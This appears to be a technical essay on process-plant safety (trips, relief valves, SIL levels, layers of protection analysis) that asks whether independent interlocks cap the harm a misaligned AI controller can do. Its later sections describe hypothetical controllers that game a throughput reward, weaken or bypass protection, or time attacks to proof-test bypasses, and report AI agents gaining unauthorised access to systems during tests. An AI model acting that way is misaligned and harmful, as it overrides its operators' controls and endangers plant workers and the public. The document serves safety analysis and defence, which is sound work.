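# Whether independent safety interlocks cap the damage a misaligned AI controller can cause

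## How a plant is controlled and how it is protected

A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks or forces an action when a set condition holds. For example, a washing machine's interlock keeps the door locked while the drum turns. Refineries, chemical works and gas terminals have many interlocks. Their designers keep the most important ones separate from the control system that runs the plant day to day, so that they can still work if that system fails. Engineers developed this arrangement to deal with stuck valves, broken sensors and faulty software, but it now also matters for misaligned AI controllers, which are learned control systems or AI agents that pursue something other than what their operators want. How much damage such a controller could do depends partly on whether the separate equipment caps the harm, meaning it limits how bad the outcome can be, or only makes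 a bad outcome rarer.

Suppose, for example, that a gas vessel normally operates at 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure, and is rated for 16 bar. Gas arrives from a 60 bar supply, passes through a control valve that restricts the flow, and leaves through an outlet to the rest of the plant. If the control valve opened fully and the outlet could not carry the extra gas away, the pressure in the vessel would climb towards 60 bar, almost four times its rating. Two safeguards are meant to prevent this. At 14 bar, a trip (the automatic action of a safety function) closes a shutdown valve on the feed line that is physically separate from the control valve. At 16 bar, a relief valve on the vessel opens and lets gas out.

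### A pressure rise, step by step

The basic process control system (BPCS) runs the plant in normal operation, and an AI controller would be part of it or act through it. A pressure transmitter on the vessel sends a reading to the BPCS, which compares it with the 10-bar target and opens or closes the control valve slightly. These adjustments correct most disturbances, but some are too large or too sudden for the control system to handle. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds that a disturbance can begin in the control system's own hardware or software.

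Suppose the control valve goes fully open, either because it has jammed or because the BPCS has sent it a wrong command. The gas flows the same way in either case. The pressure rises, and the control loop that would normally respond by closing the valve has failed.

At 12 bar, say, an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond, perhaps by sending a colleague to close a valve by hand. If the pressure is rising by 1 bar a minute, the operator has two minutes before the trip. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that operators in a well-designed system fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. It allows one in a hundred at best, and only for sites that have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Operators also often monitor and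 control the plant through the BPCS, so their response, as Lundteigen notes, is not fully independent of normal control. If the BPCS wrongly shows a steady 10 bar, an operator has little reason to act.

At 14 bar the trip closes the shutdown valve. Gas stops entering the vessel, whatever position the control valve is in. Production also stops, and it does not resume by itself, because under the HSE guidance a trip should not reset automatically unless the site has a good justification.

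If the shutdown valve sticks or closes too slowly, the pressure reaches 16 bar and the relief valve opens. In the simplest relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening, and the disc lifts once the gas pushes harder than the spring. The released gas goes to a flare. Norwegian petroleum rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment. According to Lundteigen, the usual way to meet this requirement is to pair an instrumented shutdown with a mechanical relief valve, since the two have little technology in common.

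If the relief valve fails as well, the vessel or its pipework may leak, and the gas may ignite. The remaining safeguards deal with the consequences. Gas detectors detect the leak, an emergency shutdown system isolates sections of the plant and cuts power to equipment that could produce a spark, and firefighting gives people time to leave. *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, includes the surrounding community's emergency response in its list of layers. They call the independence of each layer from the others an important premise.

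Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer only if it can stop a given accident sequence on its own, so the number of layers the vessel has depends on what causes the pressure to rise. The BPCS can count as a layer if the cause is a downstream blockage and the control loop is healthy, because it may well deal with the rise, but it can't count if it caused the rise itself. HSE guidance goes further and treats control system failure as part of the sequence that starts the hazard, rather than treating the control system as a way to reduce the risk. A misaligned controller that opens the valve has therefore removed the first layer and may also have weakened the operator's response, leaving the trip and the relief valve.

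### The parts of a safety function

The trip at 14 bar is a safety instrumented function (SIF), which is one specific protective task. The safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out this task and others like it to bring the plant to a safe state. It consists of sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and is separate from normal control.

Each function has a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. On the vessel, the sensor is a second pressure transmitter, which sends its readings to the SIS and not to the BPCS. The logic solver compares each reading with the 14-bar setpoint, which engineers call "high high" to distinguish it from the alarm's lower "high" setpoint. The final element, which physically acts, is the shutdown valve and the devices that drive it. HSE describes actuators as frequently the most unreliable part of a trip. It also warns against assuming that a control valve can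 shut off a flow completely. The trip has its own valve for that reason, and because the fault may be in the control valve itself.

Separation has practical limits. Functions in the same SIS normally share a logic solver. Lundteigen also describes offshore plants where the process shutdown and emergency shutdown systems close the same valve, each through its own solenoid valve. Anything safeguards share makes common-cause failure possible, where one cause disables several safeguards at once.

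Engineers often use "interlock" for all of this equipment, but the narrower usage in HSE's guidance helpfully separates protective interlocks from trips. A trip reacts after the plant has crossed a limit, while a protective interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that could start the hazard. On the vessel, such an interlock might stop the feed valve from opening while the outlet is shut.

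Most trips work by removing power. Typically, an electrical signal from the logic solver keeps a small solenoid valve energised, the solenoid valve lets compressed air through to the shutdown valve, and the air holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the pressure reaches 14 bar, the logic solver drops the signal, the air escapes and the spring drives the valve shut. A cut cable, a power failure or a burst air line has the same result. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", and they call a device fail-safe if it goes to its safe position when such faults occur. Similarly, a transmitter that detects an internal fault can send a value outside its measuring range to show that the measurement cannot be trusted.

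Fail-safe design occasionally shuts the plant down unnecessarily, which Lundteigen regards as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production. It also does not cover every fault. A spring may fail to move a valve that corrosion has seized. A transmitter that has drifted and reads 10 bar when the pressure is 15 does not trigger the logic solver. Faults like these can go unnoticed for months because the safety function does nothing visible until it is needed.

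Plants use proof tests to find hidden faults in their safety functions. To test a pressure transmitter, technicians first close a manual valve to isolate it from the process, and the control room inhibits the function's output so that the test doesn't stop production. The technicians then raise the pressure at the transmitter to the trip setpoint, and the control room checks that the logic solver has registered it. While the output is inhibited, the trip is under bypass, meaning that it has been disabled deliberately and usually temporarily. The site needs another way to protect against the hazard during that time.

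The spring on the shutdown valve pushes it closed because stopping the gas makes this particular vessel safe. A safety function puts the plant into a safe state, which is usually stopped and de-energised but depends on the process. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility shuts down, while some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run out of control. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to continue to an airport. Where safety requires keeping something running, or injecting chemicals to stop a reaction, the protection needs electricity, air or water. HSE warns that such active protection depends heavily on these supplies and may be particularly vulnerable to a common failure.

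The equipment that triggers the protection also varies. Hardwired protection uses relays or fixed circuits, so changing its logic means changing the wiring. Programmable protection uses software on a controller intended for safety use. Mechanical protection, such as the relief valve, responds directly to the pressure and needs no electrical signal.

Until the 1980s, relays did most of this work. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted whether they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to inspect than wiring and easier to alter, and its faults could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered them. Industry adopted programmable systems anyway because they could diagnose their own faults and handle far larger plants. Efforts to use them safely produced the standards that now govern the field.

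### Demands and safety integrity levels

A demand is an occasion on which a protection layer has to act. The pressure reaching 14 bar is a demand on the trip. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the layer does not work when that happens. If the layer fails independently of whatever caused the demand, a simple product gives the frequency of the event it was supposed to prevent:

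frequency of hazardous event = frequency of demands × PFD

A trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 fails on average once in 200 demands. With one demand a year, it fails to stop the pressure rise once in 200 years. The inverse of the PFD, here 200, is the risk reduction factor.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are four grades of required reliability for safety functions, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The bands below come from the standard IEC 61508.

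| Level | PFD, low-demand operation | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, high-demand or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety function works in low-demand mode if it faces, on average, no more than one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as a railway signalling system does. When demands are rare, the relevant measure is the chance that a hidden fault is present when a demand occurs. When they are frequent, a demand will come soon after the function fails, so the measure is the failure rate, which is close to the accident rate.

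A trip's demand mode thus depends on how often it has to act, and on the vessel those demands will often come from the BPCS. HSE guidance therefore asks designers to ensure that control system failures do not place demands on the protection more often than its design anticipated.

A SIL applies to one safety function, not to a whole system. A higher level is not automatically better, because high-SIL equipment tends to be complex and hard to maintain and may stop production more often. Lundteigen adds that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they do not believe they could build and operate a function that reliable. Process plants mostly spread protection over several layers and use SIL 1 or SIL 2 functions, more rarely SIL 3. Railway signalling, which has few other layers of protection, relies on SIL 4.

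### From hazard analysis to a required SIL

Setting the required level starts with hazard analysis, a structured study used to list accident sequences and decide which safeguards are needed. The best-known method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A group who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance go through its piping drawings section by section, combining process quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure" at the gas vessel, they list the causes, such as a control valve that is wrongly open, then the consequences and the safeguards already in the design, and judge how frequent and how severe the event would be.

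The next step compares the risk with what the company or regulator will tolerate. Lundteigen works through a tank that has the same two safeguards as the vessel. A valve fault threatens to over-pressurise the tank once a year, and the tolerable frequency is once in 1,000 years, so the safeguards together must reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. The relief valve takes a factor of 10, which leaves 100 for the trip:

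1 per year × 0.1 (relief valve) × 0.01 (trip) = 0.001 per year

A PFD of exactly 0.01 is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen uses the stricter level, SIL 2. If the target had been once in 10,000 years, the designers would have needed another safeguard or a more reliable trip.

By this calculation, both safeguards fail together and the tank goes over pressure once in 1,000 years on average. The accident is then about as severe as it would have been without them. The safeguards therefore make the accident rarer, but this figure does not by itself establish that they cap the damage.

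Most hazards have more than one cause. Process companies commonly assess such hazards with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts give each cause a row, multiply its frequency by the failure probabilities of the layers that apply to it, and add up the rows. In Lundteigen's example, the total is one explosion in 833 years, against a target of one in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function that opens valves to the flare, with a PFD of 0.05, reduces this to one in about 16,700 years.

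In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst can credit the basic process control system (BPCS) with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, and only if the problem did not start in the BPCS. If it did, the analyst enters 1, which means no credit. Engineers already did not rely on a control system to correct its own failures, so the method applies unchanged to a learned controller.

### What the two standards cover

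IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission in 1998, is the general standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology in any industry. It sets requirements for hardware, software and the way people work across a 16-phase life cycle, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. Its main users are manufacturers, typically to have a transmitter or a safety controller certified. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, and its main users are the companies that own plants and the engineering firms that assemble safety systems from certified or proven products. Nuclear plants, machinery and railways have their own standards. Functional safety standards do not address the design of purely mechanical devices, such as the relief valve on the vessel, but the risk calculation still includes the valve's contribution.

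IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin (2008) explains in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that the standard assumes risk never falls to zero. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. Ladkin, who is critical of the standard's definitions, gives the example of an airliner that overran a runway in Quito in 2007 and had to be scrapped. Nobody was hurt, so under IEC 61508 it was not a hazardous event. Under that definition, a loss that injures nobody, however expensive, does not by itself call for a safety function.

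Safety functions are also designed for particular hazards. The trip on the vessel, for example, is there because someone identified "more pressure" as a hazard. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing major-hazard sites, a site's safety report must show a direct link between the SIS and the hazard it protects against.

Both standards are built around two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when a component wears out or breaks, and the defences are spare components, self-diagnosis and proof tests. Systematic failures come from people's mistakes, such as an incomplete specification, a level transmitter with too short a range for the tank, a calibration procedure applied wrongly, or an error in a program. Their probabilities are hard to estimate, and a PFD calculation leaves some of them out. The standards therefore address them with reviews, documentation, competent staff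 and stricter methods at higher SILs. HSE's guidance, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, says that using a learning system for direct process control "should be considered novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

A hazard analysis can list a misaligned controller as one more way for the control system to fail, and the trip responds to pressure whatever the reason for the rise. Estimating how often that failure would occur is harder. The lowest failure rate that the HSE guidance allows a plant to claim for an ordinary control system is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years, and the plant must support the claim with operating experience, reliability analysis or industry data. Those sources cover equipment breaking down and contain no information about how often a controller might open the valve on purpose.

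## The argument that interlocks bound the harm, and the controllers it must cover

Nobody knows how often a controller might open the valve on purpose, but this matters less if the trip closes the shutdown valve every time. Some engineers generalise from cases like this and conclude that separate protection bounds the damage any control software can do, whatever its goals. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

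1. The protection works when a demand occurs. On the vessel, the transmitter reads the true pressure, the logic solver reacts and the shutdown valve closes in time.
2. The protection is separate from the controller. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, so no single fault or command affects both.
3. The controller has no authority over the protection. It cannot move the 14-bar setpoint, put the trip under bypass or reset it afterwards.
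4. The protection covers every dangerous state that the controller can bring about. If the controller can create a hazard through temperature or level as well as pressure, a safety function exists for each.
5. The safe state is harmless, and the harm has no route outside the plant. Closing the feed injures nobody, and the controller cannot do damage elsewhere, for example through the plant's products or its network connections.

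If all five premises hold, every path from normal operation to a dangerous state crosses a limit at which the protection acts. The controller cannot prevent it from acting, and the plant ends up in a condition that hurts nobody. The worst the controller can do is stop production. This is true even if the controller's goal is to cause an explosion, because none of the premises depends on its goals.

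Failure data and proof tests provide statistical support for the first premise. An inspector can check the second and third against drawings, wiring and access settings. The fourth is harder to establish because it claims that the hazard analysis has missed nothing, and the fifth depends on the process and on who relies on it. The argument holds only if all five are true, since even a perfect pressure trip doesn't protect against a temperature hazard that nobody listed.

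### Why the argument needs no knowledge of the software

An engineer who accepts the premises does not have to understand the controller. This is much of the argument's appeal, since a trained neural network has no program logic that a reviewer could read line by line. The owner can also replace the controller without changing the trip.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, worked through this reasoning within functional safety. Braband was at Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company, and Schäbe at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. Analysts set a safety integrity level (SIL) according to the consequences if the control system behaves wrongly. At this stage they treat the control system "as a black box anyway", so an AI system can replace a conventional one without changing the method. For example, a nursing robot that carries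 patients would need a SIL, but an assistance system normally would not if a human can always override it.

It is difficult to show that the AI inside the box meets its safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, although Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not about every use of AI. They treat machine learning as very large-scale curve fitting. An assessor would have to check that the model suits the problem and that the training data resemble the situations the system will face, then estimate how often it will still be wrong.

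Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" from a single measurement. SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of up to 0.1, and they give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm. The algorithm's 0.05 has to cover both its sorting errors and the uncertainty of learning from a limited sample. They remark that even this toy case leads to complex mathematics. Relying on a track record is no easier, because they put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single installation.

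Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid all this. Either the AI system's behaviour has no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple safety system, with the necessary SIL, checks the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks dangerous reactions. In the second case, the safety system takes over full responsibility for safety, which is the interlock argument in brief. A risk analysis has to support either option.

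The black-box approach works better for consequences than for frequencies, which depend on the controller itself. Braband and Schäbe's method addresses frequencies by requiring that an AI system's errors be statistically predictable. This requirement is reasonable for a classifier that sometimes mistakes left for right, but much harder to meet if the errors depend on what the system is trying to achieve.

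Other work divides the responsibilities in the same way. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards, reports that ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 international report on trustworthy AI, deals with safety-critical functions only by referring to classic safety functions such as light barriers. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), an AI system predicts how hydrogen spreads and informs the operators, while an independent shutdown system with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function.

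Developers of general-purpose AI often call measures that control a model's risks "guardrails". In *New white paper* (2024), which announces a white paper on AI guardrails, the University of York questions whether the concept is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI.

A safeguard's effectiveness can also depend on what information it receives. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on allowing or denying commands to industrial controllers, using 15 pairs in which the same command was safe in one machine state and dangerous in another. For instance, setting a machine's speed to 100 RPM is acceptable when the light curtain, a beam that detects people reaching in, is clear, but not when it is blocked. No model could reliably distinguish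 the paired cases using the command text, even with the safety rules added. When the models were also given the machine's state, the best judged 13 pairs correctly and the worst judged none correctly.

A guardrail that only reads text therefore cannot replace an interlock, which measures the state with its own sensor and applies a fixed rule. A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 pairs right, but Taukoor and colleagues caution that this was not an independent safety test, because the same rules had defined the correct answers.

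### A cap on severity or a reduction in frequency

People who call the harm "bounded" may mean either a cap on its severity or only a reduction in its frequency. If D(c) is the worst damage that a controller c can cause, a cap is a fixed amount D_max such that

D(c) ≤ D_max for every controller c

A safety function that occasionally fails supports a different kind of statement, about averages:

average yearly loss = demands per year × PFD × loss per accident

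Suppose that a rupture of the gas vessel would cost $100 million, and that the trip is the only safeguard, with a PFD of 0.005 and one demand a year. The average loss is $500,000 a year. A plant that lost exactly $500,000 every year and could never lose more would have the same average, but its losses would be capped. The trip misses one demand in 200 on average, and a missed demand can still end in a $100 million rupture, so the trip's risk reduction factor of 200 does not limit a controller to a 200th of the damage.

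The five premises therefore establish a cap only if premise 1 holds without exception, which no SIL guarantees. Even SIL 4 allows at least one failure in 100,000 demands. If premise 1 means that the protection nearly always works, the premises show only that interlocks make harm less frequent, and the controller influences the number of demands.

A cap on damage is easiest to defend when it doesn't depend on any device acting. If the gas supply could not exceed 15 bar, for example, no valve command could raise the pressure in a vessel rated for 16 bar past its limit. According to the introduction to the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 (replaced in 2016), an inherently safe process design is usually the best way to achieve safety, and protective systems can then deal with the remaining risk.

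Research on AI controllers often assumes some of the argument's premises, which can hide the difference between capping harm and making it less frequent. Taukoor and colleagues, for example, assume that the controller and the hardware interlocks behave as specified. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built premises 2 and 3 into a simulated acetone plant, where language-model agents supervise the basic process control system (BPCS) but are not allowed to bypass 11 independent safety functions.

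Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios. Without the agents, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at a loss of $399,000 under the assumed prices. When the agents used any of three of the four language models and their actions were checked, it stopped in five to eight. With the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked its actions, 15 times when a language model judged them and seven times when fixed rules did. Bad decisions in this simulation reduce production, which is consistent with the interlock argument. However, the benchmark scores the agents on stops, money, rejected actions and computing cost, not on physical damage.

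Alhazmi (2026), of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, makes a current version of the argument in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. Alhazmi had language models manage abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The models could choose only from a limited set of actions, and a program checked each choice. Alhazmi argues that these limits bound the consequences of an incorrect decision, and that this is the appropriate standard for a layer that leaves the safety instrumented system (SIS) in place.

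The interlocks in this simulation stop the plant as soon as its true state crosses a limit, whatever the instruments read. A real trip depends on a transmitter, a logic solver and a valve, so the experiment assumes premise 1 and does not test it. Alhazmi does not claim a formal guarantee or a SIL.

### Three controllers to test the premises on

The conclusion covers every possible controller, so the premises must hold even for the difficult ones. Three kinds of controller differ in how their behaviour relates to the interlocks.

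The faulty controller fails at random, regardless of whether the trip is working. On the vessel, it might wrongly open the control valve once in ten years, and the trip would very probably be working that day. This controller is not misaligned, because it pursues nothing its operators do not want.

Language models can fail in roughly this way. In Alhazmi's experiments, three of the 156 runs with a model in charge ended in a trip. In one of them, GLM-5.2 misread a disturbance that would have corrected itself, intervened several times and drained a vessel down to its low-level interlock. Models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention, but only this one had serious consequences.

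The exploiting controller optimises a flawed objective and does whatever the rules don't forbid to score well on it. If the vessel's owner rewards it for throughput, it might hold the pressure at 11.9 bar, just below the alarm, because more gas flows there and the objective omits wear on the equipment. Breaking the vessel is not its goal, but a trip stops production and lowers its score, so it has an incentive to avoid trips by any available means. If premise 3 is false, those means include weakening the protection.

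In Alhazmi's study, the checking program looked at one proposed action at a time. In two of the three failures, the trouble built up over a longer period through actions that each passed the check. Those models failed by mistake, but a controller rewarded for getting past the check might find the same weakness.

The planning controller works towards harm and knows how the plant operates. It can time its actions, for example to a proof test when the trip is bypassed, and look for a hazard that the analysis missed. It is the hardest case for all five premises because it would search for any that is false.

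A general-purpose model can already work out much about an unfamiliar plant. Alhazmi's main model, Claude Sonnet 5, had no training for the task, but it received a description generated from the plant's instruments and control settings and could try actions in a simulator. It identified the underlying fault in all 15 of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a trip. The test was somewhat generous, since the model chose from a list of twelve diagnoses and Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of its answers matched. Recognising a fault is also easier than planning an accident, but both require understanding how the plant responds.

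The planning controller deserves consideration because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*; Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). The agents accessed computer systems rather than plants. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) adds that most of the year's incidents happened in deliberately difficult security evaluations. The agents were trying to complete their tests, so they are closer to the exploiting controller than to one that seeks harm.

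### How the safety standards treat deliberate acts

The safety standards were written for the faulty controller. They also partly cover the exploiting controller, because a flawed objective is a specification mistake and therefore a systematic failure. But unlike an ordinary specification error, an exploiting controller can adapt when a safeguard blocks it.

The safety standards mention deliberate acts but mostly leave them to security standards. CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), a technical report on using the two sets of standards together, assigns unintentional hazards to safety and intentional threats to security.

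The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains that IEC 61508 requires a hazard analysis to consider malevolent or unauthorised action where this is reasonably foreseeable. If the analysts find such a threat, they should carry out a security threats analysis, and then a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. The standard refers them to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on both.

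IEC 61511 goes somewhat further. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment that identifies the SIS's vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them (including intentional attacks on hardware and programs), and the possible consequences. The design of the SIS must then be resilient against those risks. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, presents this clause as a major widening of the standard's scope.

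Other documents leave out deliberate attacks altogether. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial communication, states that its specification on functional safety describes no measures against malevolent attacks. Whoever builds the final application needs to carry out a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443.

The chapter describes three ways an intruder, whether a person or malicious software, can undermine safety. First, the intruder can create a hazard, for example by letting too much material into a reactor where the reaction gives off heat. Second, it can make a known hazard more frequent. If the safety analysis assumed that the reactor would overheat once a year and it now overheats every day, the reactor may wear out early and the analysis no longer applies. Third, it can interfere with the safety function itself by blocking its sensor inputs or changing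 its program.

Creating new hazards tests premise 4, making hazards frequent tests premise 1, and interfering with the safety function tests premises 2 and 3. A misaligned controller could do the first two without breaking into anything, because it already operates the valves.

The author concludes that the clauses are not enough to protect plants against known weaknesses. IEC 61508 requires analyses and documentation but no specific security measures. IEC 61511 requires access control without giving guidance on who should have access.

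Access control also has a more basic limitation. It keeps out unauthorised people and programs, but the plant's owner has authorised the planning controller to operate the control valve. The closest human equivalent is a malicious employee, and the chapter's author notes that cybersecurity experts consider such insiders one of the greatest threats. Access control can still support premise 3 if it denies the controller any way to change the safety system. But it cannot stop the controller from misusing the control valve, so the vessel's survival still depends on the trip and the relief valve.

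## Physical limits that no command can change

The relief valve is harder for a controller to defeat than the trip, because it contains no software. A controller might be able to disable a programmable trip, but no command can change how hard the valve's spring pushes. Some limits don't need a spring, because the equipment can't produce the dangerous condition.

### Limits that need no device to act

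Suppose the compressor feeding the gas vessel cannot deliver more than 12 bar, well below the vessel's 16-bar rating. The pressure then stops rising at 12 bar however the controller sets the valves and however often the trip fails, so the compressor's limit is a cap in the strict sense. The hazard analysis no longer has to include overpressure from the feed.

The limit has to be a property of the equipment, though. If the gas comes from a 60-bar pipeline through a regulator that reduces it to 12 bar, the vessel depends on the regulator, which can stick open. If the controller sets a machine's speed, engineers have to calculate the maximum pressure at the highest speed the motor can reach, not the normal one. The pressure that a centrifugal pump adds rises roughly with the square of its speed, so running it 10% faster raises that pressure by about 21% (1.1² = 1.21). Even then, the 12-bar limit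 covers only pressure from the feed, and a fire under the vessel could still take it past 16 bar.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, turned this reasoning into a design philosophy, which he summed up in the title of a 1978 paper, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. The plant kept a large quantity of hot, flammable cyclohexane in circulation because only a small part of it reacted on each pass. Kletz argued that designers should try to remove such hazards before adding equipment to control them. They could use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, handle it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. Kletz was concerned with leaks and human error, but the approach also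 limits the damage a misaligned AI controller can cause, because software can't release a material that the plant doesn't have.

Small pumps and slow actuators also set limits, although these are easy to overestimate. A dosing pump that delivers at most 2 litres a minute cannot add more than 120 litres in an hour, whatever its controller commands, but it can add 2,880 litres if the controller leaves it running all day. The pump limits only the rate, so something else has to limit the total, such as a 200-litre supply tank that a person refills by hand. An actuator that takes two minutes to open a valve prevents a sudden surge and gives other safeguards time to respond, but the valve still opens fully.

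A small inventory of hazardous material limits the total amount that can escape. That inventory includes everything that can flow to the leak. A gas vessel might hold only 100 kg, but if its wall splits while it is connected to the supply pipeline, gas will keep escaping until a person or an automatic system closes a valve, or until the pipeline is empty.

### Mechanical devices

Other physical safeguards have to move or break to work. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) lists the common ones that an attacker cannot reach through a computer, including the spring-loaded relief valve, the rupture disc and the buckling pin. A rupture disc is a thin metal disc with etched lines that tears open at a set pressure. It costs much less than a relief valve but cannot close again, so it suits vessels that rarely need relief. A buckling pin holds a valve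 in position until the pressure bends the pin. It acts faster than the other two devices, and designers can use it to open a vent or close a feed.

A mechanical overspeed trip protects rotating machines. In a typical steam turbine, a spring holds a small weight inside the shaft. If the shaft turns too fast, the weight flies outwards and strikes a latch, which lets the steam valve close. This limits the energy stored in the rotor, which could otherwise break apart. Pump motors often have overload relays that disconnect them if they draw too much current.

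A non-return check valve lets fluid through in one direction only, which stops high-pressure gas from flowing backwards into weaker equipment after a pump stops. An excess-flow check valve closes when fluid moves through it faster than a set rate, as it would after a pipe breaks, and so limits the size of the leak.

None of these devices responds to commands, but any of them can fail, as when a spring seizes or a check valve leaks. Lundteigen's tank example assumes that the relief valve fails once in ten demands. Such a device therefore limits the severity of an accident only when it works, whereas the 12-bar compressor limits it even when the compressor malfunctions.

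### What the relief valve can carry away

With a 60-bar supply, the gas vessel needs a device that acts, and the device has to be large enough. If the control valve is fully open and the outlet is shut, all the gas that enters must leave through the relief valve. When gas loses more than about half its pressure in passing through an opening, the mass that gets through depends almost entirely on the size of the opening and the pressure upstream. If both valves behave like simple nozzles, the pressure in the vessel settles where the two flows are equal:

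vessel pressure = 60 bar × (control valve opening ÷ relief valve opening)

To hold the vessel at 16 bar, the relief valve's opening must be 3.75 times as large as the control valve's. Openings in the table are relative to the original control valve's, which is set to 1.

| Supply | Control valve opening | Relief valve opening | Highest vessel pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bar | Any size | None needed | 12 bar |
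| 60 bar | 1 | 3.75 | 16 bar |
| 60 bar | 2 | 3.75 | 32 bar |
| 60 bar | 1 | Stuck shut | 60 bar |

The third row shows what happens if the site later fits a control valve with twice the opening, perhaps to raise production, and leaves the relief valve alone. The relief valve still opens at 16 bar, but the pressure keeps climbing to about 32 bar, twice the vessel's rating. Normal operation doesn't reveal that the cap is gone, and a routine test might not either, because testing the pressure at which the relief valve opens doesn't measure how much gas it can pass. The controller cannot fit a larger control valve, but once the site has done so, the controller can overpressure the vessel with a single command.

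One remedy is to install a restriction orifice, a steel plate with a hole in it, in the feed line. If the hole is small enough, it limits the flow whichever control valve is installed behind it. Site staff then have to make sure that nobody removes the plate or drills the hole wider.

The same arithmetic applies if the vessel has two feed valves and the designers sized the relief valve for one of them failing open. Ignoring a double failure can be reasonable for random faults, because two independent failures rarely coincide. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, reviewed six hazard analysis methods and found that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent events as too improbable. Analysts may also dismiss the failure of a highly dependable passive safeguard as unrealistic. But two valves are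 not independent if one controller commands both. The relief valve caps the pressure only if it can carry away everything the controller can let in at once.

### The Security PHA Review

Marszal and McGlone developed a procedure for finding out where a plant has safeguards of this kind and where it lacks them. They call it a Security PHA Review, where PHA stands for process hazard analysis. It usually starts from a completed study such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and the reviewers take the accident sequences in that study one at a time:

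1. They ask whether a command through a computer could produce the cause. A control valve that closes when it should be open passes this test. A person opening a hand-cranked bypass valve by mistake does not.
2. They ask the same question about every safeguard. An attacker can reach a safety function that runs on a microprocessor, and can prevent an operator from responding by disabling the alarm or freezing the display. A relief valve is out of reach.
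3. If the cause or at least one safeguard is out of reach, they conclude that a cyberattack cannot produce the accident, and they move on.
4. If an attacker can reach everything, they look at the consequences. They leave minor ones to ordinary cybersecurity.
5. If the consequences are serious, they recommend a safeguard that no computer can reach, or else assign a security level.

In the IEC 62443 standards, a security level is a grade from 1 to 4 for the strength of a system's defences against intrusion. Marszal and McGlone choose the level based only on the consequences of an attack, because they consider it impossible to say how often deliberate attacks will occur.

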